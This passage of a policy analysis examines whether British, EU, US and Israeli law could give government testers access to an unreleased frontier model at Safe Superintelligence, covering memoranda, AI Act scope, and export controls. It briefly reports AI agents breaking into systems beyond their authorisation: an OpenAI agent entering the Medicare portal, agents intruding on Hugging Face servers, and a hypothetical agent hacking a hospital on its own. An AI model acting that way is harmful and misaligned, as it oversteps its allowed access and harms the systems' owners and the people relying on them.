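The British government has since signed broader memoranda with individual developers. The *Memorandum of understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* has a section on exchanging technical information, in which both sides undertake to improve their understanding of models' capabilities and security risks. This work "may include" a new information-sharing programme and joint safety research. The section sets no timetable, doesn't mention early versions of models and doesn't depend on a launch, so SSI could sign the same text without planning a release.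 It could also comply without ever letting the institute use a model, because the specific measures all follow the word "may".

Google DeepMind signed its memorandum in December 2025. The UK government (2025) describes it as voluntary and not legally binding. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes a separate research agreement that provides for shared access to data and ideas, and for joint publications. One of the first research subjects is how to monitor a model's chain of thought. A lab could do that research with an unreleased model, but the agreement doesn't specify which models researchers will use.

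Anthropic's memorandum is mainly about using its Claude assistant in public services, according to ITPro's *UK government signs up Anthropic to improve public services*, but SSI has no assistant to offer. Microsoft says its agreement with the institute is similar to the one it signed with CAISI in May 2026 (Geo News' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*). If the UK agreement has the same wording on timing, it could also cover a model that is never released.

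Developers have given the institute more than these texts require. The AI Security Institute says Anthropic and OpenAI supplied non-public tools and details of their safeguards for its joint work with CAISI in 2025. Anthropic also sent the institute a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview without launching a new model. An agreement with SSI could therefore work much like the existing ones, if SSI wanted one.

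### The White House's request

In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to UK AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). Anthropic explained that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". If a company can skip a British test because its model has no British users, a lab whose model has no outside users at all has an even stronger case for doing so.

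Politico then reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes an American official calling this the policy for "every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

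The institute regained wider access within weeks. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). According to the announcement, which the Emirati news agency WAM carried as *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), this followed work with developers "and the US Government". By December the institute had also tested GPT-6.2 Astra (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*).

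The reports name only OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the request. But a policy for every new frontier model from an American company would also cover SSI, so the White House would probably object if SSI offered its model to the UK first.

### Bills in Parliament

The British government had not introduced a frontier AI bill by early December 2026, though it had once promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models and a statutory footing for the institute. Even that footing was meant to strengthen the institute's "voluntary collaboration role", according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister, Feryal Clark, replied that most AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use", as recorded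 in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). If SSI uses its model only in its own offices, the point of use is outside Britain.

The most relevant proposal is for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for it in November 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee lists ten gaps in British law, including weak controls on training and internal deployment and the lack of any statutory power to access models. Under the bill, developers of designated high-risk systems would have to give independent evaluators "meaningful access". A material change in a system's capabilities would trigger a new assessment, so the duty could apply without a release. A regulator separate from UK AISI would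 enforce the rules and could pause dangerous training.

Ministers have not adopted this plan. When Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned MPs about AI at the end of November, he asked companies to work with the institute. The only bill mentioned in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services, data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. The culture department now handles the bill, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, to which the institute belonged, no longer exists. Lord Tarassenko has proposed three amendments on statutory powers for the institute, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. The government promised its own changes in October, but Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, complained that they included "no obligation on AI developers",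 as quoted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

The Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a private member's bill that would ban the development of superintelligence and make the government monitor and restrict its "precursors", according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*. The Sanders and Casar bill would do the same in the United States. Private members' bills rarely become law, and Sobel's lacks government support.

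Any of these proposals would be hard to enforce against SSI. Parliament can impose duties on companies abroad, but American courts generally don't enforce foreign fines. In October 2025 the media regulator Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for not answering information requests under the Online Safety Act. 4chan had already sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington to challenge its authority over American companies. Ofcom could at least base its claim to authority on 4chan's British users, but SSI has no known users in Britain.

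### Existing powers and SSI's presence in Britain

SSI has not announced an office in Britain, but it could employ someone who works from home there, or rent computers in a British data centre, without the public knowing.

Most British powers need some local connection. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers review deals that could threaten national security, and block them or attach conditions. Ministers usually review a deal when a buyer's stake in a company passes 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the shares or votes, but they can also review a smaller stake that gives the buyer material influence over the company's policy. A foreign company falls under the Act only if it carries on activities in Britain or supplies goods or services to people there.

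SSI's fundraising would probably have escaped review even if the company had had a London office. A single investor who supplied all the money in its 2025 round would have received about 6 per cent of the company. Ministers would have had to show that such a small holding gave the investor material influence.

The Act also covers assets, including software and valuable information, so it could apply to a model's weights. If SSI licensed its weights to a British company for use in Britain, the licence could count as gaining control of an asset, and ministers could review it. They could perhaps make a UK AISI test a condition, if testing was a proportionate way to reduce a security risk from the deal. They might be able to do the same if SSI bought a British start-up, but the risk would have to come from the purchase, so a test of SSI's main model in California would be harder to justify.

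Data protection law gives officials a power closer to inspection. The Information Commissioner can demand information and examine how an organisation handles personal data, including on its premises. The law can apply to a foreign company that monitors the behaviour of people in Britain. In 2025 the Upper Tribunal accepted that it could apply to Clearview AI, an American company that had collected photographs from the internet for face recognition. SSI may well have trained on web pages about British people, but training a general model is not obviously monitoring them. An inspector would also examine the use of personal data, not whether the model could hack into a bank's systems.

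A serious incident might give British authorities another way to obtain records from a lab abroad. If an SSI agent hacked a British hospital, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 could apply because the target was in Britain, and police could then ask American authorities to help them obtain SSI's logs. But the main offences require a person who intended the access or was reckless about the damage, which would be hard to prove if the agent had acted on its own.

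### Could UK AISI join a CAISI test?

The American and British institutes signed a memorandum in 2024 on developing tests, sharing information and exchanging staff, according to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. Whittaker explains in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that their later work with Anthropic and OpenAI was also voluntary. Both companies had chosen to work with both institutes, so these cases don't show that CAISI can bring British colleagues into a lab that has agreed only to an American test.

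For a joint test at SSI, the company would first have to agree to let CAISI in, which it has not publicly done. SSI and CAISI would then both have to accept the British staff. The White House would probably want the American review to come first. If the US government had placed export controls on the model, British staff, including any on secondment to CAISI, might also need a licence, because such controls can cover foreign nationals even inside the United States. Earlier in 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

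CAISI could test the model on its own and send the results to the UK institute, but US law makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. A non-binding memorandum would be a weak basis for sharing details of SSI's methods, and classified findings would need separate clearance. CAISI could more easily share a short list of scores if SSI gave written permission.

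UK AISI could also lend its own tests to CAISI. CAISI's staff could test SSI's model on the British simulated networks and report how many attempts succeeded. British officials could then compare the result with those of other models without seeing SSI's model or entering the company's offices. They would have to trust CAISI to set up the test well.

### The international network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

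The network's members compare testing methods and run joint exercises. An early exercise used Meta's Llama 3.1, a model that anyone could download, so the members didn't need Meta's permission. The network has no legal power over companies, and membership gives an institute no right to models that another member has tested.

Sharing between institutes also depends on what companies have told them. On 25 May 2026, Australia and Britain announced an agreement to share information on AI risks, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). Less than four weeks later, an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare portal. Australia learned of it from OpenAI in September, and there is no sign that UK AISI had known earlier.

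### Would SSI find London easier to trust?

There is a reasonable case that SSI would give UK AISI access to its model. UK AISI can't fine SSI, subpoena its staff or put export controls on the model. The US government has far more power over the company, and Anthropic's experience shows that it will use such power against a developer. UK AISI also has experience handling secrets and doesn't release all its results. Some of its tests would be hard to get from a private evaluator, because national security tests require "very sensitive knowledge", according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*.

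The institute is part of a government that works closely with Washington, so SSI could not assume that anything it told the institute would stay in London. A new regulator, even one separate from the institute, could also make labs more cautious, because ministers would want the institute's evidence when they set the rules. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

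The stronger objection is that Britain has little to offer SSI in exchange for access. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there and sell to British customers, so all three have reasons to stay on good terms with the government that don't apply to SSI. Good test results wouldn't give SSI official approval either, because the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, wrote after its first year that its tests are not "government safety certificates". Britain could offer money or computing time, but SSI seems to have enough of both.

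The institute seems to recognise the problem. On 30 November the government published the institute's letter to Burnham on the growing risks. According to a summary by Inc. Russia, the institute warned in the letter that companies use their most powerful models internally for months before release and may never release some, so governments could learn late what these models can do. The institute plans to publish draft standards on monitoring advanced models and on openness about automated research. These will be voluntary, but they could give SSI more specific commitments to agree to than the existing memoranda contain.

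## Does the EU AI Act reach a developer that places no model on the EU market?

The EU AI Act probably doesn't cover a lab that trains and uses its model entirely outside Europe. Its rules for developers of general-purpose models depend on "placing on the market", the Act's term for first making a model available in the European Union. A lab can place a model on the market without launching it publicly. A free trial for one European company would probably count, and internal use by a few employees in Europe might too. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to test a model and fine its developer, but only if the developer counts as a "provider" under the Act.

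### Models, systems and the Union market

The Act distinguishes general-purpose AI models from AI systems. A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, is one that can do a wide range of tasks. An AI system is a tool built on a model, such as a coding agent that combines the model with software for editing files. A lab whose staff use its model as a coding agent has both a model and a system.

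Article 2(1) lists who must follow the Act, and three of its points could matter to a lab that releases no models. According to *Article 2 Scope*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, point (a) covers providers that place systems or general-purpose models on the Union market, or put systems into service there. Point (b) covers "deployers" in the Union, meaning people or organisations that use an AI system. Point (c) covers providers and deployers elsewhere if "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". Only point (a) mentions models, so the duties of model developers depend on it.

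Point (a) applies to providers wherever they are based, so being American does not exempt a company. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), the most detailed legal analysis of internal use under the Act, cites scholars who trace the law to EU product safety rules. Those rules apply to a toaster made in Ohio only if it is sold in Europe.

A lab that has supplied its model to nobody doesn't seem to be a provider under the Act. Article 3(3) makes a company the provider of a model if it develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market. Under Article 3(9), placing a model on the market means "the first making available" of it on the Union market. Article 3(10) defines making available as supplying the model for distribution or use there "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays, and sets no minimum number of customers. Under Article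 3(11), supplying a system "for own use in the Union" counts as putting it into service, but this definition doesn't extend to models.

The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, doesn't seem to have changed this. *Article 2 Scope*, an online copy of the article that cites the Omnibus, has the same wording in points (a) to (c). Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for those built into regulated products, and banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It mentions no change to the duties of model providers.

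### The exclusions for research

A lab that describes everything it does as research has three exclusions to choose from.

Article 3(63) excludes from its definition of a general-purpose model any model used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A model that never reaches the market stays in that period permanently, so the exclusion could prevent officials from ever getting access to it, although similar wording in CAISI's agreements could help testers get access. The exclusion covers only research, development and prototyping, so it wouldn't clearly protect a model that also handles the company's payroll or contracts.

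Article 2(8) excludes from the Act research, testing and development activity on a model or system before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo points out that this exclusion covers work done on the model rather than work the model does. It exempts a training run and the lab's own tests, but not necessarily a finished agent that staff use every day.

Article 2(6) would be more useful to a lab that releases no models, because it has no time limit. It excludes models and systems that a developer creates and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The Act doesn't define scientific research, but Recital 25 contrasts it with "product-oriented" research, which is excluded only until the resulting system goes into service.

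Pistillo separates the two kinds of research by analogy with REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which distinguishes them by scale and purpose. Under REACH, scientific research uses less than a tonne of a chemical a year under controlled conditions, whereas product research can include improving a full-size factory. By the same reasoning, training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study that flaw would be scientific research, while using a powerful model to find more efficient ways to train the next one would be product-oriented.

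He acknowledges problems with this test. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous, but it is clearly a scientific project. EU data protection law also treats scientific research as a broad category that includes applied and privately funded work. A method that begins as pure science may also become the basis of the next commercial model.

SSI would have some trouble relying on Article 2(6). It promises "one product" on its website, so its research looks product-oriented even if the product is years away. Even if SSI replied that it sells nothing and does only research, it would find it hard to show that it had built a general-purpose model solely for science, because such a model by nature has many uses.

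### Recital 97 and internal use

The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, help judges interpret the articles but can't override them. Recital 97, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, supports both the lab and the Commission.

Under the sentence most useful to the Commission, when a company builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. A company can put a system into service for its own use in the Union, so a lab with an in-house agent in Europe might place its model on the market even if it has no customers. Pistillo finds this argument more persuasive than stretching the ordinary meaning of "market". Most labs that use a model internally will have built it into a system, because a model needs tools and access to a company's files to do much useful work.

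The lab would point to the next sentence, which says the obligations don't apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. SSI has no known product or service, so it would easily meet the first condition. It could fail the second if, for example, it used the model to screen job applicants.

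But the recital adds that models with "systemic risk" should always be subject to the relevant obligations. These are the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is one of them. The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) therefore limits the exception for internal processes to models without systemic risk. A frontier lab's main model would probably not qualify for the exception.

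The lab would still have a good argument that the "relevant obligations" are those of a provider, and that a recital can't make a company a provider if the articles don't.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how the Commission will enforce the Act. They don't bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* lists the guidelines' examples of placing a model on the market. These include offering the model through an API (a connection that lets other software use it), as a download, or within a customer's own infrastructure. They also include using the model in internal processes, but only if those processes are essential to a product or service for third parties or affect people's rights in the EU.

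The guidelines support Pistillo's case less than he suggests. He quotes only the words "used for internal processes" from their example, which makes it seem broader than it is. Under the full wording, a lab that provides no service to others and affects nobody's rights is not placing its model on the market.

He acknowledges another weakness, which is that Article 2(1)(a) mentions putting systems into service but not models. If using a model in-house were enough to place it on the market, there would be little difference between "placing on the market" and "putting into service". Legislators who wanted to cover internal use of models could have said so expressly, as California's frontier AI law does when it requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use.

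Pistillo answers that excluding internal models would be odd, because the Act could then cover an in-house tool based on a weak, specialised model but not one based on the most powerful general model. That is a sensible argument about what the law should cover, but judges may be unwilling to stretch the text to achieve it. Pistillo himself calls the matter an open question. His analysis is a chapter for a legal commentary that the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) calls the first to focus exclusively on the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

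### Notice within two weeks

Article 52 is the best argument that the Act applies before a model reaches the market. It requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model passes 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, or after it becomes known that the model will. The Commission says companies should estimate the total before the main training run begins, because they have to reserve the computing power in advance.

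The lab in the earlier example, with 20,000 chips and a 145-day run to 10²⁶ FLOP, would have to notify the Commission by day 14 if it made its estimate on the first day. That is about 131 days before the end of the run. The lab with the data-efficient method needs only about 10²⁵ FLOP. A run slightly over the threshold would last about 14.5 days, so a notice sent at the two-week limit would arrive just before the run finished.

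The Commission's guidelines currently tie the duty to notify only to compute thresholds, including one for companies that modify an existing advanced model. A lab that stayed below 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore not have to send a notice, however capable its model was. The Act can still classify the model as a systemic risk if its abilities match those of the most advanced models.

The argument for earlier reach is that Article 52 calls for notice of a model that may not exist yet. This would make little sense if a company had no duties until it placed the model on the market, so the Act must apply to some companies before then. A company outside the EU also has to appoint a representative in the EU before it places a model on the market. Providers of the most advanced models must assess risks throughout a model's life cycle, which the Commission's guidelines count from the start of its main training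 run.

But all of these rules make sense if they apply only to companies that intend to supply Europe. OpenAI can notify the Commission of a model it plans to sell there next year, but that doesn't mean a lab with no such plan must do the same. Article 52 puts the duty to notify on a "provider", which Article 3(3) defines as a company that places the model on the market.

SSI is a difficult case because it says it will eventually release something. The Commission could argue that SSI is a future provider and should give notice now. A promise of one undefined product at an unknown date is probably too vague to support that argument. An internal plan to sell the model now in training to German customers would be much stronger evidence.

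A lab that later enters the European market could also have obligations that date from before its entry. Under the guidelines, a provider that should have notified the Commission but didn't must meet the obligations from the moment its model qualified as a systemic risk. A lab that secretly planned a European launch would therefore be taking a risk if it didn't notify the Commission during training.

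In the notice, the company reports its compute estimate to two significant figures and explains how it calculated it, but it doesn't have to hand over the model. If it wants to argue that the model poses no systemic risk, it should also supply actual or predicted benchmark results, and the Commission strongly advises it to describe the model's architecture, size and training techniques. SSI would probably rather accept the classification than share those secrets. Promising good safeguards wouldn't help, because the Commission doesn't accept them as a reason to exempt a model.

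If SSI's model keeps learning, the Commission would still treat it as the same model, because later development by the same company is part of the same life cycle. The model in the earlier example uses 6 × 10²¹ FLOP a day for learning, which alone would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP in about four and a half years.

### The Code of Practice

Companies can voluntarily follow the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter covers internal use more fully than the Act does. Companies that sign agree to assess systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle" and to continue developing a model only if they judge those risks acceptable. They also describe how they use the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and treat the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk.

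A signatory's reports could be very useful to a testing institute because they cover uses that outsiders can't see. However, the Code can't extend the Act to a company that the Act doesn't otherwise cover. Pistillo warns that the Code's life-cycle measures describe what a company must do before launching a model the Act covers, not whether the Act covers a model the company never launches.

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories of the Code. X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta signed none of it. Soares doesn't mention SSI, which could follow the safety chapter voluntarily but would then have to write down far more about its model than it has ever published.

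### Four cases

**Training in California with no European contact.** If a lab keeps its model in California, employs nobody in the EU and sends no results there, none of the three points in Article 2(1) applies. The lab could train with 100 times the threshold amount of compute and still not have to notify the Commission, unless it planned to supply the model in Europe. Training on European web pages would not make the model available on the European market. SSI has no known office in the EU, so on the public evidence this case fits it best.

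Suppose three of the lab's engineers work in Paris and use a coding agent that runs on servers in California. The lab could be a deployer under Article 2(1)(b) because its staff use the agent in the Union. It has arguably also put the agent into service there for its own use, in which case the model inside the agent would count as placed on the market under Recital 97.

The lab would reply that the work is purely internal. If the model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Commission would reject that argument, and the lab would have to rely on the research exclusions. Those exclusions might not cover an agent that helps to build the lab's next model. The Commission would have a reasonable case, but its own guidelines on internal processes would weaken it. It is also unclear whether the agent is in use "in the Union" when the engineer is in Paris but the computers running it are in California.

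Classifying the lab as a deployer under point (b) would not alone give the Commission much power over it. Most deployer duties concern high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and the Omnibus has postponed the rules for those systems. The lab could also avoid deployer status under point (b) by blocking its Paris staff from using the agent.

**A private trial for one European partner.** Suppose the lab gives a German carmaker free access to the model through an API for a month. Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of placing a model on the market. The carmaker uses the model in its business, the definition covers free supply, and the Commission lists APIs among its examples. One partner is enough because the test is when the model first became available, not how many people have it.

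The lab probably couldn't rely on Article 2(8) by calling the trial a test. The exclusion for testing doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and a carmaker trying out the model on its own software appears to be doing that.

The trial would require a secretive lab to produce technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of its training content. If the model posed a systemic risk, the lab would also have to evaluate it, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Many labs would probably choose an American partner instead. The investor Martin Casado's trial of a model in August would not by itself bring that model under the Act, even if it was SSI's, because his firm is American.

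**Output used in the Union.** Suppose the lab's agent in California finds security flaws in software, and the lab emails the results to a colleague in Amsterdam. Article 2(1)(c) could cover the agent, because someone in the Union uses its output. But point (c) doesn't mention models, and Recital 97 doesn't clearly bring the model under the Act either, because the lab has not put the agent into service in the Union. The Commission might be able to apply the rules for AI systems, but probably not those for advanced models.

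The result could change if the lab sold the same report to a Dutch power company. The lab's internal use of the model would then be essential to a service for a third party. Under the guidelines, this can count as placing the model on the market, even though the customer has no access to the model.

Accidental output is different because Recital 22 refers to output that is "intended to be used in the Union". If an agent broke into a European server during a test in California, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, the lab could say that it had not intended this. The Act would therefore be a poor basis for investigating a lab whose only contact with Europe was an accident, even a serious one.

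| Case | Commission's best argument | Lab's best reply | Does the Act cover the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training in California | Early notice under Article 52 | It has no plan to supply Europe | Probably not |
| Staff use in Europe | Own use in the Union, with Recital 97 | The work is internal or scientific | Unsettled |
| Trial for one European partner | Free supply for business use | It is only testing the model | Very probably |
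| Output sent to a colleague in Europe | Article 2(1)(c) | That point covers only systems | Probably not |
| Service sold to a European customer | Internal use is essential to the service | The customer never receives the model | Probably, under the guidelines |

### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models within the European Commission, can require documents and information from a provider under Article 91. Article 92 lets it test the model when that information is insufficient or when it is investigating systemic risks. It can ask for access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to help. CAISI and UK AISI have no comparable right to test models.

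Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to comply with the rules, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall its model. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider that breaks the rules, gives false information or refuses access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Commission began using these powers quickly. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Some covered security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor models already on the market. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, so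 SSI could be among them, though nothing suggests that it is.

After the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could go further and recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

### Can it question a company that is not yet a provider?

According to Mondaq, Article 91 requests go to providers and are meant to show whether they comply with Articles 53 and 55. A lab that has placed nothing on the market could reply that it isn't a provider and that those articles therefore don't apply to it.

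The Commission could object that companies would then decide whether the law covered them. The objection would justify a short request about the lab's status, such as whether anyone in the EU uses the model or has received a copy. It would not justify a full test under Article 92, because the AI Office would first need some evidence that the Act covered the model. If the lab disagreed, the EU courts would decide.

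Designating the model as a systemic risk would not solve this problem, because designation only adds duties for a model that the Act already covers. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative, based on criteria such as the model's number of users and access to tools, or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

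Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. That is plausible for a company preparing a European launch, but the claim is too broad if it includes labs with no plans to launch there.

The AI Office might also be able to get information through the lab's in-house agent. It supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and it can request information about them. A company may ignore a simple request, though it can be fined for a misleading answer. A request made by formal Commission decision carries more weight. This route could help if staff in Paris used the agent, but not if the lab had no contact with Europe.

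The AI Office would still need to find out about that contact. Its whistleblower tool lets people who work with model providers report problems anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). If an engineer at a secretive lab used it to report a dangerous model, the most useful detail for the AI Office could be that the lab had lent the model to a European company, because that would probably make the lab a provider.

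Even then, the penalties are weak against a company without sales. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so such a lab would face at most €15 million, or about 0.2 per cent of the $8 billion that SSI has reportedly raised. Banning its model from the European market would have little effect on it, and there would be no public copies to recall. The Commission might also struggle to collect the fine if the lab had no assets in Europe.

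The Commission would also have to consider Washington's reaction. When it announced an €890 million fine against Google under another law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price", Soares reports. Pursuing an American lab with almost no European presence would carry a similar political risk, and the Commission would have a much weaker legal case.

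## Who has jurisdiction over a lab split between the United States and Israel?

The United States has the stronger legal claim over SSI, an American company with a California address. It also has most of the practical leverage, because SSI's money and chips come largely from American companies. Israel controls what happens in the Tel Aviv office and could perhaps stop a model from leaving it. Neither country has a law that clearly lets officials test the model, so the split mainly adds a second government that could obstruct a test.

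A country can make rules for its own companies even when they act abroad, but it can't send officers into another country without that country's consent. An American court could fine SSI in Palo Alto for something its Tel Aviv office did, but couldn't have that office searched unless Israel agreed.

### What is known about the two offices

On its website, Safe Superintelligence calls itself "an American company with offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv". GleanMark's *Safe Superintelligence Inc* lists three trademark applications from May 2025 by a corporation with an address on University Avenue in Palo Alto. The listing doesn't give the state of incorporation, but the federal powers at issue cover companies from every state.

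The Tel Aviv office seems to be small. In August 2026 the Hebrew edition of Globes reported that only a few of SSI's employees were in Israel. Globes' *SSI exec leaves to found AI startup in Tel Aviv* had called the office a "development center" in February and reported that Shahar Papini, a senior software engineer, had left to co-found another company. So SSI has done at least some technical work there. It is not publicly known whether the Tel Aviv staff train models, keep copies of the weights or only write software for machines elsewhere.

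SSI guards both offices closely. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that SSI discouraged employees from mentioning the company on LinkedIn and required job candidates to put their phones in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals, before they came in.

American companies often run an Israeli office through a local subsidiary, which employs the staff and assigns their inventions to the parent. SSI has not said whether it uses this structure. If it does, an Israeli order would go to the subsidiary and an American one to the parent, and a contract between the two would determine who owns a model both offices worked on.

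| Part of the lab | US legal authority | Israeli legal authority | Who has more practical leverage | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal entity | Orders and subpoenas to the parent | Orders to an Israeli subsidiary or branch | United States | Whether an Israeli subsidiary exists |
| Executives | Anyone in the country; American citizens and residents abroad | Anyone in the country; some powers over citizens abroad | The country where they live | Where each one works |
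| Researchers | Staff in Palo Alto, and their visas | Staff in Tel Aviv, including army reservists | Each country over its own office | The size and work of each team |
| Weights | Copies in the country; probably copies abroad that the parent controls | Copies on machines in Israel | Whoever can log in | Where the copies are |
| Chips and data centres | Machines in the country; many exported chips | Machines in Israel | United States | Where SSI's machines are |
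| Research records | Records the parent controls, wherever it stores them | Records in Israel | United States | Which systems the offices share |

### The January 2025 rule on model weights

Export controls are useful against a no-release lab because they apply when technology crosses a border, whether or not anyone sells it. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have required companies to get a licence before sending abroad the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule made exceptions for 18 close allies. Israel was not one of them, so SSI would probably have needed a licence to keep such a model in Tel Aviv.

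The rule never took full effect. BIS, the Commerce Department's export control office, announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). BIS formally withdrew the rule in November 2026 and removed the special category for model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Its replacement covers chips and access to them, so the United States now has no general licence requirement written for model weights.

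Ordinary export law still covers unpublished weights that leave the United States. Technology without its own export-control category can usually go to Israel without a licence, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can notify a company that a particular item needs one. The June 2026 controls on two Anthropic models show that the government will restrict models by name. To do that at SSI, it would first have to know that a model existed, which is difficult because SSI releases none.

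An export control of this kind wouldn't by itself give testers access to the lab, but a licence can carry conditions, and CAISI and BIS are both in the Commerce Department. BIS could require a licence to send SSI's model to Tel Aviv and grant it only after a CAISI test. SSI could avoid the test by keeping the model in California, so it would have a reason to accept the condition only if its Tel Aviv staff needed the weights for their work.

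Under US export regulations, who can read a file can matter more than where it is stored. A company can generally send unclassified technology to Israel, or store it there, without this counting as an export if strong end-to-end encryption protects the file and nobody in Israel gets the key.

### When a conversation counts as an export

Sharing controlled technology with a foreign researcher inside the United States can count as an export to that researcher's country, known as a deemed export. Letting the researcher read source code or explaining a method aloud can be enough. The Bureau of Industry and Security determines that country by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, and it exempts American citizens, green-card holders and people with refugee status.

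Suppose an Israeli engineer joins SSI in Palo Alto on a work visa, and a colleague wants to explain a new training method to her at a whiteboard. If the method has no category of its own in US export rules, he normally needs no licence, unless BIS has told SSI that the method requires one for Israel. Once she had a green card, he could explain it to her in Palo Alto without a licence. A video call to Tel Aviv about the same method would still be an export, because the information would leave the country.

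Many researchers don't have to worry about this, because the regulations exclude published information and basic research results that they intend to publish. SSI publishes almost nothing, so it can't rely on either exclusion for its main methods.

A broad control on SSI's model could therefore divide its research team by nationality. It might even affect Sutskever, an Israeli and Canadian citizen, unless he is also an American citizen or permanent resident. That makes the threat of a control powerful. But export controls are legally meant to keep technology from the wrong people abroad, and a court might object if officials plainly used one to force a domestic inspection. Even so, SSI's chances in court would be limited because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most licensing decisions from the usual court review of agencies.

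### Chips under the November 2026 rule

The US government has stronger legal authority over chips. It already required licences for advanced chips going to about 40 countries. A new rule that took effect on 19 November added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for qualifying American-based users, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

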